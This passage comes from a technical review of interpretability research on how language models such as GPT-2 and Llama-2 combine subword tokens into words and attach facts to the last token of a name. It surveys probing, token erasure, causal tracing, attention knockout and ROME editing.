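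Busigin and Pinter suggest that a RoPE head can pick out the previous token in one step, while a model with learned positions first has to work out which tokens are neighbours. They have not tested this, and an analysis of GPT-2 complicates it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 using mainly its weights. The layer's input at each position is a token embedding $e$ plus a position vector $p$. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, the score that determines how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$ therefore splits into four parts:

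$$(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^{\top} = e_i W e_j^{\top} + p_i W p_j^{\top} + e_i W p_j^{\top} + p_i W e_j^{\top}$$

The matrix $W$ belongs to one attention head. The term $e_i W e_j^{\top}$ depends only on the two tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues could compute it for every pair in the vocabulary without running the model on any text. For the token `iens`, head 7 ranks `_sap` first among all 50,257 tokens ("sapiens") and `Al` second ("Aliens"). For `yo`, it ranks `Tok` first ("Tokyo"). They also tested how well each head's scores identify token pairs that are frequent in web text. Head 7 did best of the twelve heads, with an average AUROC of 0.88.

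The terms that depend on position favour nearby tokens, and head 7's attention weights on real text followed the same pattern. So GPT-2 can find likely neighbours from its first layer, even though its position embeddings are learned. Attending to the right token is evidently not enough to assemble the word. In the larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the state at the last position after layer 1 closes only 2.3 per cent of the gap. The early preference for neighbours may be too loose to single out the previous token, or the heads may find it but copy too little. The weights that Kamoda and colleagues analysed can't distinguish these possibilities, because they determine where a head attends, not what it copies. They also don't explain why the model assembles some neighbouring tokens and leaves others as separate words.

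### Which layers are too early to probe

These depths set a lower limit for anyone reading the final subword. A probe there can learn about the whole word only after information from the earlier tokens has arrived. If $\ell^*(k)$ is the layer where $k$-token words reach the 80 per cent threshold, then a probe for words of up to $K$ tokens should read at a layer

$$\ell \ge \max_{2 \le k \le K} \ell^*(k)$$

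For Llama-2-7b, this means layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for words of up to four tokens and layer 6 for words of up to six. Models with learned positions or ALiBi can take until layer 17 to combine four-token words. Choosing the layer as a fixed fraction of the network's depth is a poor rule because four-token words take until layer 6 in both Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, and Pythia 6.9B, which has 32. Reading a quarter of the way up would be too early in the smaller model.

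This limit is probably too low for many purposes. The patching test leaves the later layers running, so a state could pass by holding the two pieces separately for a later MLP to combine. Llama-2-7b seems to combine the pieces of two-token words soon after bringing them together, since deleting any one MLP output after layer 3 barely lowers canonicity. But the lens of Kaplan and colleagues did not retrieve most artificially split words until about layer 8, so the information can be present for several layers before a simple method can read it.

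Reading at too early a layer can also create false differences between groups. Rare names tend to have more tokens than common ones. At layer 3 of Llama-2-7b, a probe would read most two-token names after the model has combined their tokens, but many four-token names before. It could then do worse on rare names even if the model stored just as much information about them. Comparing names with the same number of tokens, or reading several layers later, avoids this problem.

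Busigin and Pinter also built a probe that predicts from an early layer whether assembly will succeed. They averaged the hidden states of the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, did the same for the lowest fifth, and used the difference between the averages as a direction:

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

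The further a new word's state lies along $\hat d$, the more likely the model is to reconstruct the word. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7b, the AUROC was 0.94 for words in isolation and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction learned from isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 in isolation and from 0.86 to 0.99 in context.

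These figures exclude the middle 60 per cent of splits, where success is hardest to judge, so performance on an ordinary sample would be lower. The probe may also rely partly on which token comes last. Several of the worst splits in the paper end in a single letter (`d`, `n` or `r`). The test words were new to the probe, but their last tokens may have appeared in its training data. However, the scores rise over the first few layers, so the last token's identity is unlikely to explain them fully.

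### Retrieving a stored word or composing a new one

Kaplan and colleagues think that the MLP weights store words and that the model retrieves them at the last token. Besides the deletions described earlier, they tested whether the model needs the retrieved word for a later task. They split country names and asked the model for the capitals. Deleting the MLP outputs that matched the country's name cut accuracy from 88 to 41 per cent, while deleting the same number at random cut it to 74 per cent. This is stronger evidence than their lens results that the model uses these MLP outputs.

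Busigin and Pinter favour continuous composition, in which the MLP computes the word from its pieces. Their main evidence comes from multiplying the layer 1 MLP output at the last position by a factor $\alpha$. Canonicity rose from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at the normal value, $\alpha = 1$, then declined as $\alpha$ increased to 4. They found no threshold or step, and concluded that the MLP does not perform a discrete lookup.

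The conclusion goes further than the test allows. Suppose the MLP did retrieve a fixed vector $v_{\text{poor}}$ from its weights. Scaling its output would turn the hidden state into

$$h + \alpha\, v_{\text{poor}}$$

which also changes smoothly with $\alpha$. The experiment scales the output after any lookup has taken place, so it can't show whether the lookup was gradual or abrupt. It does show that the later layers have no sharp cut-off below which they ignore the MLP's contribution. A more direct test would gradually change the attention signal that enters the MLP, from `_err` to `_po`, and check whether the output shifts gradually or jumps from one word to the other.

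The two positions are also closer than they first appear. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of vectors stored in its second matrix,

$$m = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i$$

where the weights $a_i$ vary continuously with the input $x$ (Llama's MLPs compute them with an extra gate, but the sum has the same form). One can describe the same operation as retrieving the vectors $v_i$ or as composing a new vector from them. The "soft" lexicon that Kaplan and colleagues propose already allows for this, so a discrete lookup is not quite their claim. What remains in dispute is how much the model has learned about particular words, as opposed to general ways of joining pieces.

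The most detailed evidence on how models combine tokens comes from names. The *Fact Finding* series (Google DeepMind, 2023) studies how a model gets from an athlete's two-token name to a sport. The model has to respond to the combination of names, because adding up evidence from each name separately cannot work in general. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each counted towards basketball, and so did "Tim" and "Duncan", then at least one of the invented players "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" would also be classified as a basketball player.

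The researchers first tested a one-step lookup, in which single neurons detect the combination of names and supply every fact about the athlete. This hypothesis failed because cutting the connections between successive MLPs damaged the results, and the neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan mostly differed from those that mattered for others. They then considered a two-stage process, in which early MLPs give each combination a distinctive vector and later ones look up the facts. The trained MLPs did move the representation away from a simple sum of the two names, far more than MLPs with shuffled weights did. But even the early MLPs responded more strongly to known names than to invented ones, so they were doing more than mixing tokens in a general way. Composition and stored knowledge seem to overlap within the same few layers. The researchers say they mostly failed to work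 out the full mechanism.

The balance may also depend on the word. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) added the vectors of two pieces and tested whether the sum, after a fitted linear map, was closest to the vector of the whole word. This worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared" or "hotpot", than for words such as "limit". In Gemma 2 the sums matched well even when the model had processed the pieces separately, but in Llama 3 they matched well only after the model had read the pieces together. The whole word's vector comes from its own token, so these results describe how its representation relates to its parts and do not directly show how a model joins them. They also suggest that a finding from one model family may not carry over to another.

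Some newer models include an actual lookup table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that ordinary models waste early layers on rebuilding common names and phrases. Their module, Engram, uses the last few tokens as a key to fetch a stored vector, and the model then computes how much of it to add. A model with Engram outperformed one without it that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of compute. This shows that a table can take over useful work, but it doesn't show that the early layers of ordinary models were doing lookups.

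*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines two models with such tables, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Switching off the DeepSeek model's tables lowered its score on a test of facts about obscure entities by 36.8 points, from about 52. In a question about the novel *The Pianoplayers*, the model gave the fetched vectors little weight at "The" and much more at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The DeepSeek tables use up to four tokens as a key, so at the last of the three the model can fetch a vector for the whole word in one step, without relays. Depths measured in Llama-2-7b may therefore not apply to these models.

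### Names and rare words

Canonicity can only be tested against a single-token version of the word, so the tests of Busigin and Pinter leave out most names and technical terms. These are the words that researchers most need to know where to read.

Results from artificial splits could overstate or understate how hard it is for a model to combine the pieces of naturally split words. In training, "poor" rarely appears as `_po` and `or`, whereas "sapiens" always appears as `_sap` and `iens`, so the model could combine the pieces of "sapiens" more quickly. But a rare surname may have appeared so seldom that the model has learned little about how its pieces fit together.

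Google DeepMind's study of athletes is a partial check on Busigin and Pinter's findings. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brought the first name to the position of the surname, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 did most of the linking between the name and a sport. The order is the same as in Busigin and Pinter, and the depth is similar. But these were known athletes, and each part of their names was a single token. For an obscure surname split into five tokens, the depths in the table are only a starting point, and a researcher should compare several layers on the names in question before choosing one.

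## The loss of token identity at the last position

In 2024, Feucht and colleagues found that in the early layers of Llama-2-7b, the tokens of a split word or name become harder to identify with a probe at its last position. This includes the last token itself. They called the effect token erasure. The tokens might be expected to be easy to identify there, since the last position has drawn on all of them once the model has assembled the word.

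### Probes for neighbouring tokens

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe takes the hidden state at one position after a given layer and predicts one token from the vocabulary. Its target is the token at that position, one of the three before it, or the next one. Each model has 170 probes, one for each of these five targets at each of the 32 layers, the embeddings and the final output. The training data were 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

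Feucht and colleagues trained the probes on tokens of every kind, then tested them on particular kinds. One test used CounterFact, a set of short prompts that state a fact about a named subject, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. Another test used 500 Wikipedia articles, which contained 80,606 multi-token words. Some of these count as multi-token words only because splitting the text at white space left a comma attached.

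### Where accuracy falls

On ordinary Pile text, probe accuracy for the current and previous tokens declines gradually with depth, while accuracy for the next token rises. The decline is much steeper at the last tokens of CounterFact subjects. At `_Wars` in "Star Wars", the probes soon fail to identify either `_Star` or `_Wars`. Feucht and colleagues place the change "around layer 10" but plot the curves without stating the accuracy at each layer. The other tokens in the prompts don't show this drop, but the last tokens of multi-token words and names in Wikipedia articles do, in both models.

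When a name fits in a single token, the probes at that token identify the preceding token nearly 100 per cent of the time, so the drop seems to be tied to combining tokens rather than to being a name.

Part of that contrast may arise because some targets are harder to predict. The token before `_Wars` is a piece of a name, whereas the token before a one-token name is usually a common word. With 428,000 training tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, a probe has about 13 training examples per vocabulary item on average, and far fewer for rare pieces. The fairest comparison is with the middle tokens of longer names, which also follow a piece of a name. Feucht and colleagues report the largest drop at last tokens, but they are inconsistent about the other positions: a figure caption limits the effect to last tokens, while the appendix text describes a smaller drop at first and middle tokens as well.

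They checked whether the probes' training data contained fewer entities. Most test sequences, whether subjects or not, never occurred in the training sample, and the effect survived when they removed the few non-subject sequences that occurred often. This accounts for the frequency of whole sequences, but not of the individual tokens that the probes had to predict.

### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues turned the pattern into a score for any run of tokens. Its basic quantity is the drop in a probe's confidence between layer 1 and layer 9:

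$$\delta_o(j) = P^{1}_{o}\left(t_{j+o} \mid h_j^{1}\right) - P^{9}_{o}\left(t_{j+o} \mid h_j^{9}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the position that the probe reads, $o$ is the offset of the token it has to name, and $P$ is the probability it gives to the correct token. A large $\delta$ means that the token was readable at layer 1 and much less so at layer 9. For a run from position $s$ to position $e$, with $n$ tokens, the score is

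$$\psi_{s,e} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\left(\delta_0(e) + \sum_{j=s}^{e}\;\sum_{o\in\{-2,-1\}} \sigma(j+o)\,\delta_o(j)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is $+1$ if the named token lies inside the run and $-1$ if it comes before the run begins. The first term rewards a last token that becomes hard to read at its own position. The double sum takes each position in the run and asks about the two tokens before it. Drops inside the run raise the score and drops outside lower it. In "Calgary" (`_Cal`, `g`, `ary`), the position of `g` loses `_Cal`. The run `g`, `ary` therefore scores badly, because `_Cal` lies outside it. Dividing by $1+2n$, the number of terms, makes runs of different lengths comparable.

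Take "Star Wars" in the phrase "the film Star Wars", assuming one token per word. The drops below are invented for illustration.

| Position read | Token to name | Drop | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_Wars` | `_Wars` | 0.6 | + |
| `_Wars` | `_Star` | 0.7 | + |
| `_Wars` | `_film` | 0.1 | − |
| `_Star` | `_film` | 0.1 | − |
| `_Star` | `_the` | 0.1 | − |

$$\psi = \frac{0.6 + 0.7 - 0.1 - 0.1 - 0.1}{5} = \frac{1.0}{5} = 0.20$$

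In the formula, a two-token run has only two terms inside it, and neither can exceed 1, so erasure inside the run can contribute at most $2/5 = 0.4$. Yet "storm", which takes two tokens in Llama-2-7b, scores 0.716 on Pile text. The outside terms must therefore be negative, which means that the tokens before "storm" became easier to read between layers 1 and 9, by more than 0.5 in probability on average. Nine of the ten highest-scoring Pile sequences for Llama-2-7b exceed the maximum that erasure could contribute for their length. The top scores therefore reflect not just erasure but a contrast at the start of a word, where the preceding tokens become easier to read as the word's own tokens become harder to read.

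### Reading out a vocabulary

Feucht and colleagues divide a document into units by scoring every possible run of tokens. They accept runs from the highest score to the lowest, skipping any that overlap one already accepted, until the runs cover the document. In an article on Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring runs were "dramatic" (0.582) and "twists" (0.555), while ", and fast whole" scored 0.016.

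They hypothesize that the model has an implicit vocabulary, which maps groups of tokens to units of meaning such as "northeastern", "Neil Young" or "break a leg". To list it, they collected the multi-token runs that appeared more than once across the 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama-2-7b this gave about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9 per cent were multi-token words (30.6) or named entities (14.3). Recall was only 1.6 per cent, partly because the method excludes words that occur only once, but the list is still a tiny part of any vocabulary the model might have. They give no figure for randomly chosen runs, so it is hard to say how far 44.9 per cent is above chance.

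For Llama-3-8b, only 5 per cent of about 900 sequences were words or entities. Feucht and colleagues suggest that a model with a larger tokenizer vocabulary forms larger units. The list contains "gold medalists" and "by per capita income", but also "order of the NK" and "Elisio de Med". Without an independent list of the model's units, we can't tell which sequences are real units and which are mistakes. The probes show the drop clearly in both models, but the score built on it detects words poorly.

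### Deletion or a change of format

On a conference poster, Feucht and colleagues wrote that token information "disappears from certain hidden states". The probe results support a narrower claim, that a single linear map fitted to all kinds of positions fails to recover token information from those states.

Suppose that at an ordinary position the hidden state is roughly

$$h_j \approx A\,x_j + B\,x_{j-1} + r$$

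where $x_j$ and $x_{j-1}$ represent the current and previous tokens, $r$ is everything else, and $A$ and $B$ are the same throughout the text. A linear probe can learn to undo $A$ and $B$, and will then name the tokens even in pairs it has never met. Now suppose that at the end of a known name the model replaces the first two terms with one vector for the name:

$$h_e \approx v_{\text{Star Wars}} + r$$

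This vector identifies the name exactly, and the name determines its tokens, but a probe not trained on "Star Wars" has no way to connect the vector with `_Star`. Since most of the test sequences were absent from the training sample, the probes would fail even if the model had lost no information. The repeat test of Kaplan and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Llama-2-7b could often write out a whole word, including its first piece, from a last-token vector taken at layers 5 to 7, where the drop is already well under way.

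*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) also gives a mathematical argument against deletion. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in decoder models with typical components, for all but a vanishingly small set of parameter values, two different prompts never produce the same hidden state at the last token. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no matching states. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.129 apart, while the threshold for a match was 0.000001. They conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

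Strictly speaking, then, the model deletes nothing. But the theorem guarantees only that the states differ. Later layers may be unable to use the difference, in which case the information is effectively lost to the model.

The same work includes an algorithm that recovers the exact input, but it uses the hidden states at every position. It works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until one, added to the tokens already recovered, reproduces the state at that position. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on the last layer of GPT-2 and recovered 97.5 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly at its widest setting. So even at the last layer, a position's state still determines its own token if the earlier tokens are known. Neither result shows that `_Star` can be recovered from the state at `_Wars` alone, which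 Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the current token in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. Accuracy was high in the early layers, lowest around the middle of the network, and partly recovered later before falling again near the output. In a decoder, a token enters the computation only at its own position, and the causal mask keeps information about it from reaching earlier positions, so its own position can't recover the token's identity from them. If the token becomes readable again at layer 20, its identity must therefore have been present in some form at layer 15, unless the same token also occurred earlier in the text or can be inferred from the context.

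This reasoning does not extend to previous tokens, which attention can fetch again. Rizwan and colleagues also pooled all tokens, so their results do not show whether the last tokens of split words recover too. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports a similar dip and recovery in all but one of its models when probes predict the next character of a word that the model is spelling out. In that task, the word appears earlier in the prompt, so attention could be fetching it again.

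### Copying tokens and copying meanings

If the individual tokens are no longer easy to recover from the last position, the model needs another way to reproduce text exactly. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of attention heads that copy from earlier text. Token heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept heads attend to the last token of the next word. When the next word to be copied is "windowpane" (`window`, `p`, `ane`), token heads attend to `window` and concept heads to `ane`.

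Researchers disabled the token heads and concept heads separately by replacing their outputs with averages, then gave the models lists of words to copy or translate. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the token heads stopped the model from copying random tokens but left translation intact. Disabling the concept heads made it worse at translating words and producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it had been copying word for word, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

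So the model mostly copies exact text from the individual token positions and uses the last position mainly for meaning. That would explain why it can lose information about the individual tokens at the last position. The model could still copy English words with either set of heads disabled, which suggests that the last-token vector is also enough to start writing the right word. This evidence is limited because the test scored only the first token of each word and disabled only the highest-ranking heads.

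A follow-up study used these heads to look for spelling at the last token directly. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the matrices with which the 80 strongest token heads transform what they copy:

$$L = \sum_{(\ell,\,a)} O_{\ell,a} V_{\ell,a}$$

where $V_{\ell,a}$ and $O_{\ell,a}$ are the value and output matrices of head $a$ in layer $\ell$. They multiplied last-token states from Llama-2-7b by $L$ and tested whether "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" landed nearest to "dancing". For changes of spelling like this one, the transformed states generally did better than the raw ones. $L$ is itself a linear map, so some information about written form survives at the last token and comes out with the right map. The comparison was only among the words in each task, and they did not report split words separately, so the result weakens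 the case for deletion without settling it.

### How to separate the two

The simplest check is to train new probes only on the last tokens of split words. The test words should be new, but each of their tokens should occur in other training words at the same distance from the end. If these probes succeed at layer 10 where the general ones fail, the token identities are still linearly encoded, but in a different format.

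If linear probes fail, a nonlinear probe is the natural next step, but it can memorize its training data. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) compared linear probes with small neural networks on 25 models, reading split words at their last subword. The networks predicted a word's base form slightly more accurately, but they gained even more on random labels, so some of their advantage was memorization. Testing on new words guards against this, but if the model stores each name as its own arbitrary vector, no probe, linear or nonlinear, will generalize to new names.

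The model is then the better decoder. Because "Hawaii" and "hawaii" share their final token in Llama-2-7b, a researcher could swap the hidden states at the two `i` positions from layer 10 onwards, block attention to the earlier pieces so that the token heads can't read them, and prompt the model to copy the word. If the capitalization follows the swapped state, that state still carries the written form. If the model writes the right word but capitalizes it correctly only at chance, the state still carries the meaning, but the model can no longer use the written form.

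Whether the model normally relies on such information is a further question. The removal test of Yang and colleagues could help to answer it, with $w$ as the direction associated with a token:

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w\rangle\, w$$

with $w$ scaled to length 1. Applied at `_Wars` with the direction that a specialized probe uses for `_Star`, this should harm exact copying but not questions about the film, if the model uses that direction for spelling.

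### Probing for spelling and for meaning

Until someone runs these tests, a failure to find the exact tokens at the last position should be treated mainly as evidence about whether they can be recovered there, rather than about whether the model knows the word. Li and Subramani found that linear probes for a word's base form lose accuracy with depth, from about 95 to 25 per cent in Turkish, while probes for grammatical features such as tense and number stay near 90 to 100 per cent in English at every layer. Predicting one of thousands of base forms is harder than choosing among a few tenses, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Even so, probes clearly recover some kinds of information from the same vectors much better than others.

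In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for properties of words in a neutral sentence. They measured accuracy above a floor set by simple predictors, such as one that knows only the word's length. For a word's last letter, probes scored 31 points above the floor when reading the last token and 18 when reading the average of all the word's tokens. For the first letter, the average did better. The two readings are identical when a word is a single token, so the difference must come from split words. This difference would be expected if each position mainly keeps its own letters. Some of the last-letter score may come from recognizing a familiar final token such as `ing`, because the test words were new to the probes but their last tokens may not have been.

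Neither method could read word length above the floor at the word's own tokens. When the prompt asked for the length and gave three examples, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 38 points above the floor. Testing only the word's last token would have wrongly suggested that length was unavailable to the model.

For questions about rhyme, capital letters or exact wording, it therefore makes sense to read every piece at its own position, or to read the last token in an early layer. For questions about meaning, reading after the drop is better because it reduces, but does not remove, the risk that a probe relies on the final token alone, for example by learning that names ending in `burg` are towns. Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether whole-sentence vectors place a sentence closer to its paraphrase or to a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. The vectors most often favored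 the sentence with similar words in the middle layers, where the probes were also worst at identifying the tokens.

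## Facts about an entity at the last token of its name

The tokens of "Space Needle" identify a tower, but they don't include the fact that it is in Seattle. A model that correctly completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" has to add that fact somewhere between the name and the answer. In the GPT models that researchers studied first, the model adds much of this information at the last token of the name, which papers usually call the last subject token.

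### Restoring one hidden state at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found this position with a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and ran it three times on each fact:

1. They gave the model the intact prompt and saved every hidden state.
2. They gave it the prompt again, but added random noise to the embeddings of all the tokens in the name (`The`, `_Space`, `_Need` and `le`). The model could still read "is in downtown" but had little idea which building the sentence was about, so "Seattle" became much less likely.
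3. They repeated the noisy run but overwrote one hidden state with its saved value, for example the state at `le` after layer 15, and let the rest of the computation continue from there.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of position $i$ at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{\text{noisy}}\left(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{clean } h_i^{\ell}\right) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

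Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring only the state after layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Meng and colleagues call this the early site. They also found a late site in the upper layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from the state there.

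At the early site, the effect came mostly from MLPs. Restoring ten consecutive MLP outputs at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring an early hidden state at that position no longer had an effect when the later MLPs there were held to their outputs from the noisy run. Under the same condition, restoring a state from a higher layer kept most of its effect, so the MLPs had already made their contribution by that depth.

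The last token of the name was also the last token with noise, and this overlap alone could have produced the result. When Meng and colleagues added noise to the following token too, the strong effect stayed at the last token of the name. They found the same early site in GPT-J and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

### Cutting the connection to the name

Causal tracing shows that a state is sufficient to recover some of the answer. Geva and colleagues tested which positions the end of the prompt needs information from. They used GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, each with about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

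They call their method attention knockout. If $N$ is the last position of the prompt and $c$ is a position to block, they set the attention score between the two to minus infinity in every head, which makes the attention weight zero:

$$s_{N,c}^{\ell} = -\infty \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \alpha_{N,c}^{\ell} = 0$$

They did this for nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because if only one layer is blocked, the others can still carry the same information. Blocking all the tokens of the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the remaining tokens, such as "is owned by", in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 per cent. So information about the question reaches the end of the prompt first, and information about the entity reaches it later. Information about the entity arrived at the same depth whether the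 name came before or after the rest of the question.

Part of the 60 per cent drop is unrelated to names. GPT models depend heavily on the first token of any input, whatever that token is, and in many of these prompts the name comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, blocking the name caused a drop of at most 40 per cent.

They then blocked all but one of the name's tokens in GPT-2 XL. The prediction usually survived when the last token was left unblocked, but its probability typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent when only the first or second-to-last token was. This is the most direct evidence that the end of the prompt depends on the last token in particular, although information could still have reached the end of the prompt through the words in between.

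### The attributes rate

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token of a name to see what it contains. In GPT-2 XL, the hidden state for the ice hockey player Mark Messier gave mostly "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at layer 25. By layer 35, the tokens it gave included "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

They turned this observation into a score. For an entity $s$, they retrieved up to 100 Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it, split them into tokens, and removed common words and very short fragments. This left a set $A_s$ of about 1,100 tokens that are likely to have something to do with the entity. If $T$ is the set of the 50 tokens that the lens ranks highest at some position and layer, the attributes rate is

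$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

If 24 of a state's top 50 tokens appear in the entity's paragraphs, the state scores 48 per cent. Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would score about 2 per cent, though a realistic baseline is higher because some words appear in paragraphs about almost anything.

Geva and colleagues compared four positions: the first token of the name, its last token, the token after the name, and the last token of the prompt. At the last token of the name, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent in both models. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rate at the other three positions.

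The low rate at the first token is expected, since the model has not yet received the full name there. The low rates at the token after the name and at the end of the prompt are harder to interpret. The lens lists tokens that the model might write next, and after "Beats Music is" those will include many words such as "a" and "the". Facts about the company may be present in a form that doesn't appear in the top 50. The comparison shows where attributes are easiest to read with this lens, but determining whether later positions also hold them requires patching or trained probes.

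### Where the attributes come from

The model's layers must add most of what the lens finds at the last token, a process Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment. Some associations are already present in the token embeddings. `iPod`, for example, is linked to Apple before the model does any computation. To test whether such associations could explain the high rate at the last token, Geva and colleagues applied the same score to the embeddings, and the results were too low. The highest-scoring token of each name averaged 19.3 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 28.6 per cent in GPT-J, and the average of all the name's embeddings scored only 4.1 and 11.5 per cent. Many names split into fragments with few useful associations, such as `Piet`, `ro`, `Men` and `nea` for the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea.

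They then deleted either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at the last token of the name, ten consecutive layers at a time. Deleting early MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88 per cent, while deleting attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

The early MLPs also help assemble the name from its pieces, so deleting them might prevent the model from identifying the entity. But assembly also needs attention, and deleting attention did much less damage, so failed assembly is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Individual MLP outputs also seem to supply facts. For the hockey player Brett Hull, one of the largest contributions in layer 4 was a vector whose top tokens included "Hockey", "ESPN" and "NHL". Geva and colleagues found such examples by hand and did not measure how common they are.

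### How the model selects one attribute

The causal mask helps explain why the model would gather so many attributes. It blocks attention to later tokens, so the state at the end of "Beats Music" is the same whether the rest of the sentence concerns the company's owner, its founders or its headquarters. That state has to be useful in all of these cases, and a later step has to select the relevant attribute.

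Geva and colleagues looked for that step by applying the lens to the output of each attention layer at the end of the prompt. They counted an extraction event whenever the top token matched the model's final prediction. At least one such event occurred in 68.2 per cent of prompts for GPT-2 XL and 76.7 per cent for GPT-J. These figures are the basis for the claim that about 70 per cent of predictions fit the mechanism. MLP outputs at the same position met the criterion for 31.3 per cent of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41 per cent in GPT-J.

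Attention can extract the correct answer even when that answer is not the leading candidate at the name's last token. At extraction, the correct answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the lens reading of that token and first in the attention output. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave attention the name's hidden states from early layers instead of later ones, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

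Models also extract facts from positions other than the last token of the name. Blocking that token alone reduced the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL from 68.2 to 37.7 per cent, so more than half of the extractions still occurred. When the end of the prompt could read only itself and the last token of the name, the rate was 44.4 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 34.8 per cent in GPT-J. "Enrich at the name, extract at the end" describes the main route for many facts, but a good deal of information takes other routes.

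### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues offered another kind of evidence, which later work has called into question. They changed facts in the model's weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's internal activation at the last token of the name, and the value $v_*$ is an output that makes the model give a new answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle. The edit is

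$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The choice of $\Lambda$ guarantees that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, keeps the change small for the other keys in the layer. Edits worked best in the middle layers with a key from the last token of the name, roughly where causal tracing had found the early site. They took this as confirmation that the fact is stored there.

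Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that inference fact by fact. For 652 facts in GPT-J, they compared the causal tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME edited the fact at that layer. The two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Editing layer 6 worked well even for facts that tracing located in much later layers.

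Successful edits are therefore poor evidence of where a fact was stored, since a change in one layer can override what other layers contribute. The result weakens the claim about token position much less, because Hase and colleagues compared layers, and they still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of the last token of the name. To read a hidden state, a researcher needs to know where information is present during the computation, and tracing measures that more directly than editing does.

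Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, argue against calling the stored content "knowledge". After they used ROME to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". An edit about who treats a "toothache" did not carry over to "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that ROME edits work in only one direction. An attribute read from the hidden state at the end of a name may therefore be tied to that wording rather than to a general record of the entity.

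Niu and colleagues also report that the division between an early MLP site and a late attention site is unstable. It disappears when the task is grammatical agreement, and many traces of individual facts don't show it either. These results count against any claim that all facts follow the same path, but they don't explain why some do and others don't.

### Recall and guesswork

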